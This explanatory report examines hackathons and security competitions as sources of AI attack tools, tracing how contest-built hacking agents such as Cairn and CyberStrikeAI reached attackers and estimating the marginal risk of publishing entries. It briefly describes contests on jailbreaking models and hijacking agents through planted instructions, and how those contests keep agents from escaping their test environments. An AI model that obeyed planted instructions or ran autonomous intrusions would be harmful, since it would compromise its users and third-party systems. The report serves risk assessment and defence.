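# Hackathons and student competitions as sources of AI attack tools: risks, rules and review

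## How hackathons and competitions make and publish attack tools

At hackathons and security competitions, people build something or solve set problems against a deadline, usually for prizes. In some, the task is to make an attack, such as a program that breaks into a computer or a message that gets an AI model to do what its makers forbid. Many organisers then publish what the contestants made so that others can learn from it.

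An attack tool is software, a prompt collection or a written method that helps someone break into a system, defeat an AI model's safeguards or misuse biology. Most attack tools are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for protection or harm. A bank can use a hacking program to find weak spots in its own network, and a thief can use the same program to break in.

An event involves four parties. The organiser runs it. The sponsor supplies money, models or prizes and often sets conditions. The host platform provides the website, the scoring software or the practice systems. The contestants do the work. One company can hold several of these roles at once.

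### Four kinds of event

A hackathon is a time-limited event at which teams, often of people who have just met, choose a project and try to make something they can show at the end. Falk, Nolte and colleagues define hackathons similarly in *The Future of Hackathon Research and Practice* (2022), and add that a team may acceptably finish with nothing. Chinese hackathons typically last 24, 48 or 72 hours and require a working demo at the end, according to *这届大学生，狂卷黑客松* (2026), Huxiu's article on the student craze. The SANS Institute, a security training company, ran a longer one in early 2025, giving entrants a month to build AI tools for security work.

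In a capture-the-flag contest, teams break into practice systems to retrieve hidden strings, called "flags", that prove they succeeded. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes two main formats. A "Jeopardy" contest sets separate, purpose-built puzzles that each team tackles on its own. In an attack-defence contest, teams compete to take and hold the same machines. Florida State University ran a four-hour contest for its students in November 2025, and more than 30 teams registered.

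A bounty event pays for attacks that work against real products. At Pwn2Own, which the security company Trend Micro runs, researchers demonstrate unknown flaws in commercial software for cash. The AI equivalents pay for jailbreaks, inputs that make an AI model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. These contests are a form of red-teaming, attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In October 2026 the start-up Gray Swan opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents through instructions planted in web pages and other material the agents read (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

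Student competitions are open only to students and may run for most of a year. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which five university teams built automated red-teaming bots and five built coding assistants meant to withstand them. Amazon gave each team $250,000 in sponsorship, according to Amazon Science's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI*. Some events fit more than one category, such as the Florida State event, which was both a student competition and a capture-the-flag contest.

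### How many events there are

China held nearly 500 hackathons in the first half of 2026, by a count that Huxiu takes from a Chinese community site for AI contests. According to Major League Hacking's *What is a hackathon?*, the student league, which works mainly in North America and Europe, had 184 hackathons in its 2025 season, and more than 150,000 people took part in those and its other programmes. The largest hackathon database listed almost 1,200 events for 2021, and Falk and colleagues expected the true number to be much larger.

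Capture-the-flag contests are fewer, but a single one can be very large. *CTFusion* (2026) reports 192 online contests between January and August 2025, based on the calendar site CTFtime. One 2025 contest, Cyber Apocalypse, drew 8,129 teams.

Most hackathons have nothing to do with attacks. The students who talked to Huxiu had made a game about a duck trying to escape Nanjing without being eaten, a short science-fiction film, and a system that shows dormitory residents whether the washing machines are free. These hackathon totals don't separate out the events where participants are asked to produce attacks, so they measure the whole field and are of little use for estimating the supply of attack tools.

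### What contestants produce

The most familiar product is hacking software, increasingly in the form of a hacking agent, which is an AI model joined to software that lets it plan and carry out a break-in with little human input. One such agent won the Florida State contest with 215 points, against 205 for the best human team. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) stresses that this agent ran on a general-purpose commercial model with off-the-shelf connecting software. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), the Spanish firm Alias Robotics reports that its own agent took first place at several events and won a $50,000 prize. A capture-the-flag contest can now leave behind an agent that solves many unfamiliar puzzles, which is more useful elsewhere than the solution to a single invented puzzle.

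Contests to attack AI models produce jailbreaks and collections of inputs that worked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that one public competition on hijacking AI agents produced 2,679 successful attacks.

In biology, the product is a design or a laboratory method. For example, Edinburgh students designed an arsenic-detecting bacterium in 2006 for iGEM, a yearly contest in engineering living things. A written method can be an information hazard, which is a risk from spreading true information, even if nobody shares a working sample.

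### From brief to reuse

A submission passes through five stages: the brief, the build, the demonstration, publication, and reuse by strangers. Fewer people can stop or change it towards the end.

**The brief** sets out the task, the rules and the judging. Changes are easiest at this stage, because nobody has built anything. The organiser can reword the task, and the sponsor can decline to pay for it. The AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, asked for software that repairs flaws as well as finding them. The sponsor can also choose who enters. Amazon Science's rules for the 2026 *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* set aside two weeks for the sponsor to review applications. Most capture-the-flag contests are less selective, and Janse van Rensburg and Baker found that the usual entry restriction, if any, was location. A brief may include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal or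 account action against people who test a system within stated rules.

In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), researchers report asking the organisers of a beginners' university contest about their AI policy. The organisers replied, in good faith, that language models were not much help and that the contest needed no policy. This left contestants free to use an agent like the one that won at Florida State.

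Contestants mostly control the build stage. Organisers and mentors can steer a team, but Falk and colleagues note that hackathons enforce fewer rules than workshops, classrooms and similar gatherings. A host platform has more control if the work happens on its own machines. Kahn reports that Gray Swan's public contests offer only models with their safeguards in place and run them in closed-off test environments, which the company monitors for escapes. A human has to operate each agent, and Gray Swan bars contestants who ignore an agent doing things it shouldn't. These controls deal with accidents during the event, but contestants still leave with what they have learned.

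Most of a typical hackathon entry is existing code. In *One-off Events?*, Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues (2022) traced the code in 22,183 hackathon projects and found that only about 9% of the code files were created during the event. Teams drew heavily on existing packages and frameworks. A reviewer who looks only at the code written during the event could therefore miss what the whole program does.

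At a hackathon demonstration, judges watch the tool run and can question the team, mark it down or disqualify it. A Jeopardy contest normally has no demonstration. The scoring system checks the flag automatically, so no person has to look at how a team got in. After a demonstration at Pwn2Own, Trend Micro reports each flaw to the maker of the product, which then has 90 days to issue a fix before the full technical details come out. This is called coordinated disclosure, which means first telling whoever can fix a flaw, and publishing only after a fix or an agreed delay.

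Publication is the last stage at which an attack tool or its data can be kept out of general circulation. The contestant can withhold it, as can the organiser, sponsor or host if the rules give them the right. Practice varies widely. Kushwaha, who started the hackathons of the developer community WeMakeDevs, writes that all their projects go on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The SANS Institute planned to select high-quality entries and publish them as open-source tools. Two contests on hijacking AI systems differed in how much attack data they published. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) included all the data its organisers had collected. The organisers of the contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* released their test kit without the attack texts, published only a subset of the attacks on models whose weights anyone can download, and gave the full data to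 government AI institutes in Britain and the United States.

A pre-release review checks a submission for possible misuse before it becomes public. Judges cannot do this if the entry form requires a link to a public repository, because contestants must then publish their work before any judge sees it.

Contestants also publish their own work. Capture-the-flag teams have long posted write-ups explaining their solutions, and Janse van Rensburg and Baker advise organisers to release challenges and solutions after the contest so that others can benefit. Public write-ups may be becoming less common. Schneider et al. (2026), in *To Play or Not to Play*, counted 11 for their own contest in 2019 and one in 2025. They say that teams now share more write-ups in closed chat groups, which organisers may find harder to follow than a public page.

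Diffusion is the spread of a tool from its makers to other users through publication, copying and adaptation, and it includes reuse by strangers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that other projects copied about a third of the code that teams had created at hackathons after the events ended. Most of the creators did little to encourage this and did not know whether it was happening. The study covers ordinary software, much of it for web pages, and counts only exact copies, so it does not show how often people reuse attack tools.

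Once a published tool has been copied, its author can withdraw it and the host can take down the page, but neither can recall the copies. The developer of ARTEX, a hacking agent that attackers had started using, removed it from GitHub in October 2026, but Cox (2026), in *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'*, found several people still distributing it. The company ThreatBook also discontinued its tool CyberStrikeAI after it was misused, but independent copies stayed online, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Neither report is evidence about hackathons or competitions, but a contest entry on a public site would be just as hard to recall. How much such a copy matters depends on its marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what would have happened without it.

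### How events differ from ordinary research

A research project usually takes months, and supervisors, colleagues and reviewers see drafts along the way. A hackathon or competition fits the same work into days. Prizes go to whatever works by the deadline, so a team that spends time thinking about misuse has less to show at the end. Teams often have to share their code to prove that their work is real, whereas a researcher might decide later whether to share it.

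Hackathons also attract newcomers. At a student hackathon in Leeds in February 2026, which had 172 places, 82 people were attending their first hackathon, according to University of Leeds' *LeedsHack 2026 gains Major League Hacking status and a record turnout*. AI coding tools have made it easier for newcomers to take part, and students of journalism, languages and film now enter Chinese hackathons. Newcomers can still be skilled at attacks. The best performer in Gray Swan's original contests was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading models to break their rules. But first-timers are less likely to know that it is customary to report a flaw, or whom to tell.

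Hackathon teams generally don't ask anyone to approve their projects, whereas university scientists need an ethics board's approval to experiment on people. Adding a board would only partly help, since these boards exist mainly to protect the people being studied and might not consider who else could use a hacking tool.

Long student competitions are more like research than hackathons are. The 2026 Amazon contest ran from a training camp in February to finals in September, and teams worked under academic supervisors. Each team has to publish a research paper on its methods and findings, according to Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge*.

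### What events are good for

Organisers mention training more than any other benefit. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says capture-the-flag contests attract more young talent each year and build skills for a career in cybersecurity. This is plausible, though ENISA helps to run such contests. Hacking agents also complicate the claim. Schneider et al. write that teams without AI now have very little chance of winning, so a high score may no longer show what a student can do alone.

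Gray Swan offers beginners' challenges and certificates, and recruits its top performers by inviting them to work on testing jobs for clients. It needs these recruits because, as its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn, fewer people are able and willing to attack the newest AI systems now that the work has become more technical.

Contests also let people who do not work for a product's maker test it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Gray Swan's recurring public contests, and the company entered its model, Beam, in the autumn 2026 event. That event was not fully independent, because Reflection, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind funded its prizes.

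The easiest benefit to count is the number of flaws found. In *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, Childs reported that contestants at the May 2026 event demonstrated 47 previously unknown flaws in three days and earned $1,298,250. That is about $27,600 per flaw. The contest's disclosure rule gives the products' makers time to work on fixes before the flaws are made public.

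## AI hacking tools that attackers took up, and where they came from

In April 2026 a hacking agent called Cairn came third in a contest held by the cloud-computing business of the Chinese company Tencent. Its developer put the code online. By September criminals were using an agent of the same name against online marketplaces, and in November the Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies mentioned it in warnings about automated attacks. Cairn is the clearest known case of attackers adopting a contest entry. But ARTEX, the best-known tool in that autumn's attacks, came from a pseudonymous developer and has no known link to a contest.

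### The Tencent hackathons

Tencent Cloud has held two hackathons in which contestants had to build agents that could do penetration testing on their own. Penetration testing means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The first contest, in November 2025, drew 238 teams with 518 participants, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon*. It lasted seven days and had 14 stages. Participants came from universities including Carnegie Mellon, Imperial College London and Tsinghua, and from companies including Alibaba and Huawei.

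The second contest, in April 2026, was more than twice as big. *Cairn*, by that tool's developer, oritera, reports 610 teams and 1,345 participants. This is consistent with the event's public catalogue, Tencent Cloud's *Tsec-Hackathon*, which lists more than 800 teams across both contests.

Tencent strictly limited manual hacking at these events, so each successful team finished with a program that a stranger might be able to run.

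The catalogue links to the code of 21 entries, 14 from the first contest and seven from the second. It lists each team's rank and, for most teams, a short summary of the design. For three of the leading teams in the second contest, it includes presentation slides and videos. It also links to complete logs of every team's exchanges with AI models. Tencent Cloud describes this as material for security professionals to learn from, but an attacker could equally use it as a ranked guide to which agents work best.

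Tencent encouraged teams to publish but probably did not require it. The top ten teams received cash, from 60,000 yuan for first place down to 5,000 for seventh to tenth, and the 20 leading open-source contributors received a certificate and a trophy. The catalogue lists eight of the top ten teams from the first contest but only three of the top ten from the second. Nearly all of them should appear if publication was compulsory. However, the catalogue does not reproduce the full rules, so Tencent may have required publication without enforcing it.

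### Whether the attackers' Cairn is the contest's Cairn

The catalogue credits Cairn to a team called Bytex, the only team to solve every problem. It reports that Bytex came third and spent 7,692 yuan, less than a fifth of the 40,000 yuan prize. On the tool's own page, oritera also reports third place, with a score of 54 out of 54, so the contest entry and the published tool are the same project.

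The best evidence connecting that project to attackers comes from *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), an investigation for the security company NorForge. Snorre examined Cairn control panels that their operators had left open on the internet. Each task in these panels has an "origin" and a "goal". The agents post their discoveries as "facts" and their planned next steps as "intents", and a person can add "hints". oritera's page uses the same five terms in the same way. Both also describe Cairn as a general problem-solving engine that people can use for hacking, among other things. Two unrelated programs would be very unlikely to share all of this as well as a name.

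This evidence is strong but circumstantial, because it rests on the name and the design rather than a comparison of the code, and attackers may have modified their copies. The case is weaker for the framework that Google named. According to Cox, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, states that hackers are using CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI. The name alone does not identify the program, but Google probably meant the same Cairn, because several other security companies had by then found attackers using an open-source hacking agent of that name.

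The exact publication date is also unclear. According to oritera, the complete system first ran at 4 a.m. on the day of the contest, so the finished version almost certainly went online in April 2026 or later. Amazon's security staff found an attacker's Cairn server on 10 September, within about five months of the contest.

### What attackers did with Cairn

The earliest reports concern theft. In September the company Gambit Security described a criminal campaign against online marketplaces and found Cairn and two other AI tools, Hermes and Strix, on the attacker's server. Snorre followed up and by 19 October had found more than 20 open Cairn panels that were probably malicious. One Chinese-speaking group ran 14 of these panels, which together held over 1,100 attack projects, mostly against organisations in the United States, Japan and Australia. The group seemed to want lasting access to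 shops' payment systems so it could make money from them later.

Each project in a panel is an attempt, and many fail. One successful attempt put malicious code on the website of a major American retailer. A day after Snorre's article, Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, attributed the attacks to at least three groups.

Snorre saw no obvious sign of state-sponsored hacking but pointed out that state-sponsored groups would presumably know how to secure their panels. Later reports described targets that would interest spies more than thieves. One was *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Zorz's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), published the same day and apparently about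 the same attacks, reported that Chinese-speaking attackers had gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations they targeted.

The server that Amazon found belonged to a China-linked attacker who was targeting universities in East Asia. It held the history of the attacker's instructions, which shows in unusual detail how well Cairn worked. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that the attacker supplied network addresses and an objective, and Cairn's agents chose the steps. One attempt failed after 148 actions over 16 hours, and another failed after more than six hours of trying over 30,000 combinations of login details.

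In one case, though, Cairn may have found a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Zorz (2026) reports in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* that the flaw was in an AI application for medical imaging and that the agents exploited it after a day of failed attempts. A human attacker might well have given up by then, but an agent that fails often can still be useful to someone who can leave it running.

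Cairn also has legitimate users. Snorre found many panels that apparently belonged to professional testers, some of whom had exposed their clients' weaknesses by leaving the panels open. The tool's page tells users to get permission from a system's owner and makes them solely responsible for what they do. This may protect the developer legally, but it did not stop attackers from using the tool.

### ARTEX

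A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026, according to *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), a report by Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco. ARTEX works similarly to Cairn. The user gives it a target and an objective, one agent divides the work into tasks, and other agents carry them out and add their findings to a shared record. Autumn-27 intended it for authorised testing, but attackers began using it within weeks.

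Attacks increased quickly in the autumn. In September, Google had described the more advanced attackers as only starting to move from simple prompts to agents, according to its later report *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). By the time that report came out on 30 October, Google was advising companies on how to deal with break-ins by ARTEX and similar tools. McCarthy and Ramati's *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (2026) counts 20 newly disclosed incidents over about the next three weeks. McCarthy and Ramati work for Wiz, a cloud-security company, and say requests for its help after break-ins had tripled. Wiz sells such help, so it benefits from reports of high demand.

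Many of the attackers who used ARTEX were unconnected. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that abused the tool. One of them, Storm-0940, has links to the Chinese state and tried to use ARTEX to compromise software suppliers, according to McCarthy and Ramati. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes findings by the security company CrowdStrike that another China-linked group used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations, not all necessarily breached, in at least 14 countries in the 11 days from 17 October.

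The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November, according to Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*. The alert listed government, healthcare, telecommunications, legal, defence, financial services and semiconductor organisations among the targets, Cox reports. Some attacks took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining high-level access, according to ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026).

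Experts disagree more about whom ARTEX helps than about its speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told ABC News that the tool exploits familiar kinds of flaws, but that people who once lacked the skill to hack now need only the intent. The best-documented users fit this description poorly. Microsoft's six groups used ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing, and in CrowdStrike's case, an experienced group active since 2021 directed the agents.

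There is some evidence that less skilled people used ARTEX too. Its control panel was open to the internet by default, and McCarthy and Ramati found that many operators never secured it, often leaving the original password in place. The agents also put words such as "pentest" in the names of accounts and files they created, which made attacks easier to detect. One would expect beginners to be this careless, although careless operators are not necessarily beginners.

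#### Withdrawal and copies

Autumn-27 took ARTEX off GitHub in October and replaced it with a statement that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent". Autumn-27 denied any association with the attacks and said that ARTEX would become closed-source and the public version would receive no further updates.

Attacks continued, and McCarthy and Ramati tracked one campaign, which they named ARTEX-Harvester, from late October to mid-November. They linked it to activity at more than a dozen organisations. By then ARTEX had hundreds of forks, which are separate copies of a project that other people can change and republish. Some developers had also published versions in other languages, which made the tool easier to use for people who could not read the original Chinese interface. Cisco Talos concludes that the open-source release, and the forks that stayed online afterwards, almost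 certainly helped different groups adopt the tool.

Nobody knows how many copies of the code exist, but Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and open to the public when the company looked. The count leaves out installations that their owners had hidden properly and may include some that belong to legitimate testers or researchers, so the number of attackers could be higher or lower.

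No available evidence ties ARTEX to a hackathon or contest. Cisco Talos attributes it to Autumn-27 alone, and it does not appear in Tencent's catalogue. Autumn-27 might have entered a contest under another name, but nothing suggests this. A tool shared on GitHub can evidently reach attackers without the prizes, deadline or publicity of a contest.

### Where the other tools came from

CyberStrikeAI, which The Hacker News describes as a product of the company ThreatBook, was very probably a contest entry before ThreatBook owned it. Tencent's catalogue lists a tool of that name in 17th place in the first contest, and both sources describe software written in the programming language Go. It is not clear whether the team wrote the tool for the contest or entered one it already had.

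ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and discontinued the public version about two months later. By then people had made more than 1,300 forks of it. The security company Kaspersky had found attackers using the tool against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America, where it helped them move from surveying a network to taking full control of it. Like Cairn, CyberStrikeAI carried a notice that it should be used only on systems that the user owned or had permission to test.

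The sale matters to organisers because whoever enters a tool in a competition may not control it later. Others had already copied the project when ThreatBook took it over, so ThreatBook could only warn users that the remaining forks might be unsafe.

HexStrike AI appears to be the work of an individual, since its code belongs to what looks like a pseudonymous personal account. Google found that a dark web toolkit advertised as purpose-built actually ran on HexStrike AI, other open-source software and public AI models, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. Buyers of such a toolkit may not know whose work they are using, and the original developer has no say in the sale.

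PentAGI's origin is less clear. It has its own product website, which is weak evidence that a company or an organised team built it. Cisco Talos found more than 700 PentAGI installations that anyone could reach over the internet. That figure shows that PentAGI is widely used, but not whether the users are attackers or testers.

The measures of spread below are not comparable with one another, because researchers counted different things for each tool.

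| Tool | Apparent origin | Known contest link | Evidence of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairn | Contest team | Third, Tencent, April 2026 | More than 20 open panels, probably malicious (Snorre) |
| CyberStrikeAI | Contest team; later bought by a company | 17th, Tencent, November 2025 | More than 1,300 forks (The Hacker News) |
| ARTEX | Individual | None | 2,557 systems had hosted it (Check Point) |
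| HexStrike AI | Probably an individual | None | Part of a toolkit on sale to criminals (ITPro) |
| PentAGI | Unclear | None | More than 700 reachable installations (Cisco Talos) |

### How far these cases generalise

Two of the five tools competed in a contest, but that proportion may not hold for attackers' AI tools in general, because these five are only the ones that security companies noticed and named. A popular open-source agent with an unprotected control panel is easier to notice than a private one. McCarthy and Ramati also saw attackers using custom-built tools and general-purpose agent software. Russian-speaking hackers ran a system called exploit_agent in the attack that Google considers the first to be fully automated (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Including tools like these could change the proportion considerably.

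Attackers took up at least two of the 21 projects in Tencent's catalogue. The true number could be higher, because attackers can rename a tool or use it without leaving a recognisable trace. This proportion is not a reasonable estimate for hackathons in general, because Tencent asked every team for an agent that could break into systems by itself, and few events ask for anything so directly useful to an attacker.

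The two cases suggest that a contest ranking is a poor guide to later misuse. CyberStrikeAI came 17th, outside the ten places for which the catalogue lists cash prizes, so a check on the prize-winners alone would have caught Cairn but missed CyberStrikeAI. Attackers may care less about a contest score than about whether a tool is easy to install and works with the AI model they already use.

It is also hard to say how much the contests contributed. Cairn's developer finished it just in time for the second contest, so the deadline probably affected when it appeared, and the result gave it publicity, but the developer might have built and published it anyway. Some attackers also had other tools. The server that Gambit Security examined held Hermes and Strix as well as Cairn, so its owner might have managed without Cairn.

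## Estimating what one more published tool adds

Before a contest starts, the organiser has no tool to examine and can only judge the kind of tool the brief asks for. To estimate its marginal risk, the organiser compares what would happen if the best entries were published online with what would happen if they weren't.

Studies of misuse often skip part of this comparison. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper about AI models that anyone can download, sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk, including estimating how much harm already occurs and checking how well existing defences work. Only one of the seven earlier misuse studies it reviews covers all six steps.

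### Five questions about the tool

An estimate can start with who could use the tool. Publication makes little difference to experts who could build it themselves, or to people who couldn't get it to run. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call the range of ability between these groups the "Goldilocks zone". A paper describing a method may help only skilled programmers, whereas a finished program with installation instructions extends the zone to near-beginners. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable attackers, such as governments, because those attackers need other people's work least.

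The organiser should then ask what skill the tool replaces. A script that automates one routine step saves an expert a little time, but an agent that finds a target's weak points and works out how to exploit them can replace years of training. It also saves work, even for experts. Ghandour (2026), in *ARTEX Didn't Invent New Attacks. It Ended Our Grace Period*, argues that ARTEX can do in hours what used to take a skilled hacker days. An organiser with enough time could test how much a similar existing tool helps people with no security training, much as researchers have compared AI models with ordinary internet access as sources of dangerous biological information.

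The next factor is whether substitutes already exist. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing a new release with existing tools and commercial AI models, and treats the added risk as minimal if the release only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. By late 2026, several free hacking agents were available. But a substitute only counts if the same people could use it for the same purpose with about the same money and effort.

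If there is no substitute yet, the organiser needs to know how soon one would appear. A hacking agent's abilities depend heavily on the AI model it runs on, so it matters how quickly freely downloadable models catch up with the leading closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the best downloadable models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap may be wider for the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a newer downloadable model beat the one AISI had ranked highest but was still well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking.

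It is harder to say how quickly the software around the model catches up. ARTEX, which works much like Cairn, appeared about three months after the contest that Cairn entered, and other agents were available before either. This suggests that another tool with a familiar design would appear soon, though a new design could take longer.

The last question is how fast defenders can respond. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software, where a fix may take weeks and then install itself automatically, with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. Building owners could fully fix that weakness only by giving up master keys. Even software fixes can be slow. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examined flaws that outsiders had privately reported to a group of large American technology firms. Before the firms had access to a new AI model for finding flaws, they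 fixed only 28% of the reported flaws within 90 days. A hacking agent poses a different problem, because no single fix will stop it from trying weak passwords and forgotten accounts.

### A simple estimate

The answers feed into a short calculation:

added attacks = attacks per month with the tool × share that would not otherwise have happened × months until an equivalent appears

As an invented example, suppose attackers use a published contest entry in 40 attacks a month, a quarter of those attacks would not have happened without it, and an equivalent tool would take three months to appear. The release then adds 40 × 0.25 × 3 = 30 attacks. If attackers already have good alternatives, so that only 5% of the 40 monthly attacks are extra, and an equivalent tool is one month away, the release adds 40 × 0.05 × 1 = 2 attacks.

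The first result is 15 times the second, although the tool is equally popular in both cases. The difference comes entirely from the share of extra attacks and the wait for an equivalent tool, the two numbers an organiser is least likely to know. Investigators can count some of the attacks that use a tool, but nobody can observe what the attackers would have done without it.

An organiser should therefore try a range of values instead of a single estimate. If publishing the entries would be acceptable even at the high end, the organiser doesn't need a more precise figure. If the decision changes within the range, it is worth asking a few security professionals what attackers already use. The monthly figure of 40 attacks also needs a range, because it could be far too low for a popular agent. One group's Cairn panels alone held more than 1,100 attack projects.

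The estimate also depends on the baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a more elaborate version of this method. It estimates the risk in scenarios ranging from phishing to state espionage, first without AI and then with every attacker using it fully, and takes the difference as the marginal risk. This is a sensible way to study AI as a whole, but it would exaggerate the effect of a single contest entry because attackers already have AI. For an organiser, the right baseline includes every other available tool.

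The formula counts a failed login attempt and the theft of a hospital's records as one attack each, so an organiser may want to count only serious break-ins. It also assumes that the tool's advantage lasts until an equivalent appears. If defenders could make the tool useless sooner, the calculation should stop at that date. An equivalent built from the published code shouldn't count, because it would not have existed without the release.

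Estimates also go out of date quickly. In 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* rated the marginal risk of downloadable models for automatically finding software flaws as low, partly because no attackers were known to have used them successfully for that purpose. In 2026, according to Ghandour, the FBI found that attackers ran ARTEX most often on Chinese models, especially those of DeepSeek, which publishes models for anyone to download. The organiser of an annual contest should redo the estimate each year.

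### Whether publishing flaws leads to more attacks

There is little direct evidence on what happens after someone publishes a hacking agent, but researchers have studied the publication of software flaws for more than 20 years. One of the most direct measurements comes from Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* They matched attacks on 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, to 328 randomly chosen flaws. The attacks took place in nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003.

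Publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day compared with keeping it secret. Releasing a fix for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48. When the flaw and its fix came out together, attacks rose by 0.25, too small an increase to rule out chance.

These averages are unreliable. Almost all of the 0.74 comes from three observation periods in January 2003, and the other five comparisons average about zero. When Arora and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between flaws, the effect of publication fell to 0.11, and releasing a fix for a public flaw seemed to add 0.17 attacks. Their results on speed may be more useful. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no fix, but 16 days if there was one, probably because attackers could study the fix to find the flaw.

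They also looked at exploit code, a working demonstration of how to use a flaw, and found no significant effect on the number of attacks. This test was weak because their statistical model already had a separate term for almost every flaw that anyone attacked, which left very little for exploit code to explain.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, had much more data. They compared full disclosure (telling everyone at once) with limited disclosure (telling the software's maker or security companies first). They say on LSE's business blog that they used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to a summary by Bhattacharya.

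Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more firms. The effect was stronger when many flaws came out at about the same time, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overstretched defenders. But full disclosure did not change the total number of attacks, and the attacks also ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham take this as a sign that full disclosure also sped up defenders, and they do not conclude that limited disclosure is better. Firms that react slowly would probably do worst under full disclosure, since they would face earlier attacks before their defences were in place.

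#### Exploit code and its use

Newer studies have measured how quickly exploit code appears, with very different results. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, cite a study by Householder and colleagues that found exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws, with a median delay of two days and a mean of 91. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) gives a median of 12 days for serious flaws that attackers are known to have used. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's own data on exploited flaws, the median was 610 days when the code appeared after disclosure. The studies cover different flaws and sources, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy use the first dated record of the code, which may be later than its release.

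The time from published code to its first use in an attack is even harder to measure. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy discovered that one of their data collectors had been recording the publication of exploit code as an attack. This mistake accounted for 40% of the attack dates in their first measurement, and would have made it look as if attackers used new code immediately.

Many attacks also start too early for publication to have caused them. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite work by Charrier and Weiner on 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, 97 of which attackers used as zero-days. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google measured an average of 63 days to exploitation in 2018. The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* gives the latest figure as minus seven days, which means that attacks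 now tend to start before there is a fix.

Publication can still turn a rare attack into a common one. Bilge and Dumitraş studied 18 zero-days and found that the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times after the flaws became public.

Mosk's study offers the best recent evidence on whether more published material leads to more attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a group of mostly large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws. Mosk compared these firms with others that lacked access. The Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese firms.

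Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China. By this comparison, the number of Glasswing firms' flaws that had public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly as much as disclosures did. But the number that attackers used within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws that promise the best return. Because the numbers are small, they can't rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks, though they do rule out a doubling.

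### Applying these findings to hacking agents

Arora and colleagues' theoretical model helps show which of these findings might apply to agents. It gives the number of attacks on a flaw as N × m × κ × F, where N is the number of attackers, m is the share who know about the flaw, κ is the most attacks each can launch, and F is the share for whom attacking is worth the cost of getting exploit code.

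Publishing a flaw raises m, and publishing exploit code raises F. A hacking agent can raise F for many flaws at once, because it can write or adapt exploit code itself. It can also raise κ, because one person can leave it running against many targets. If Mosk is right that limited capacity kept attacks down after Project Glasswing, a tool that expands capacity could have a larger effect than we would expect from the study of single flaws.

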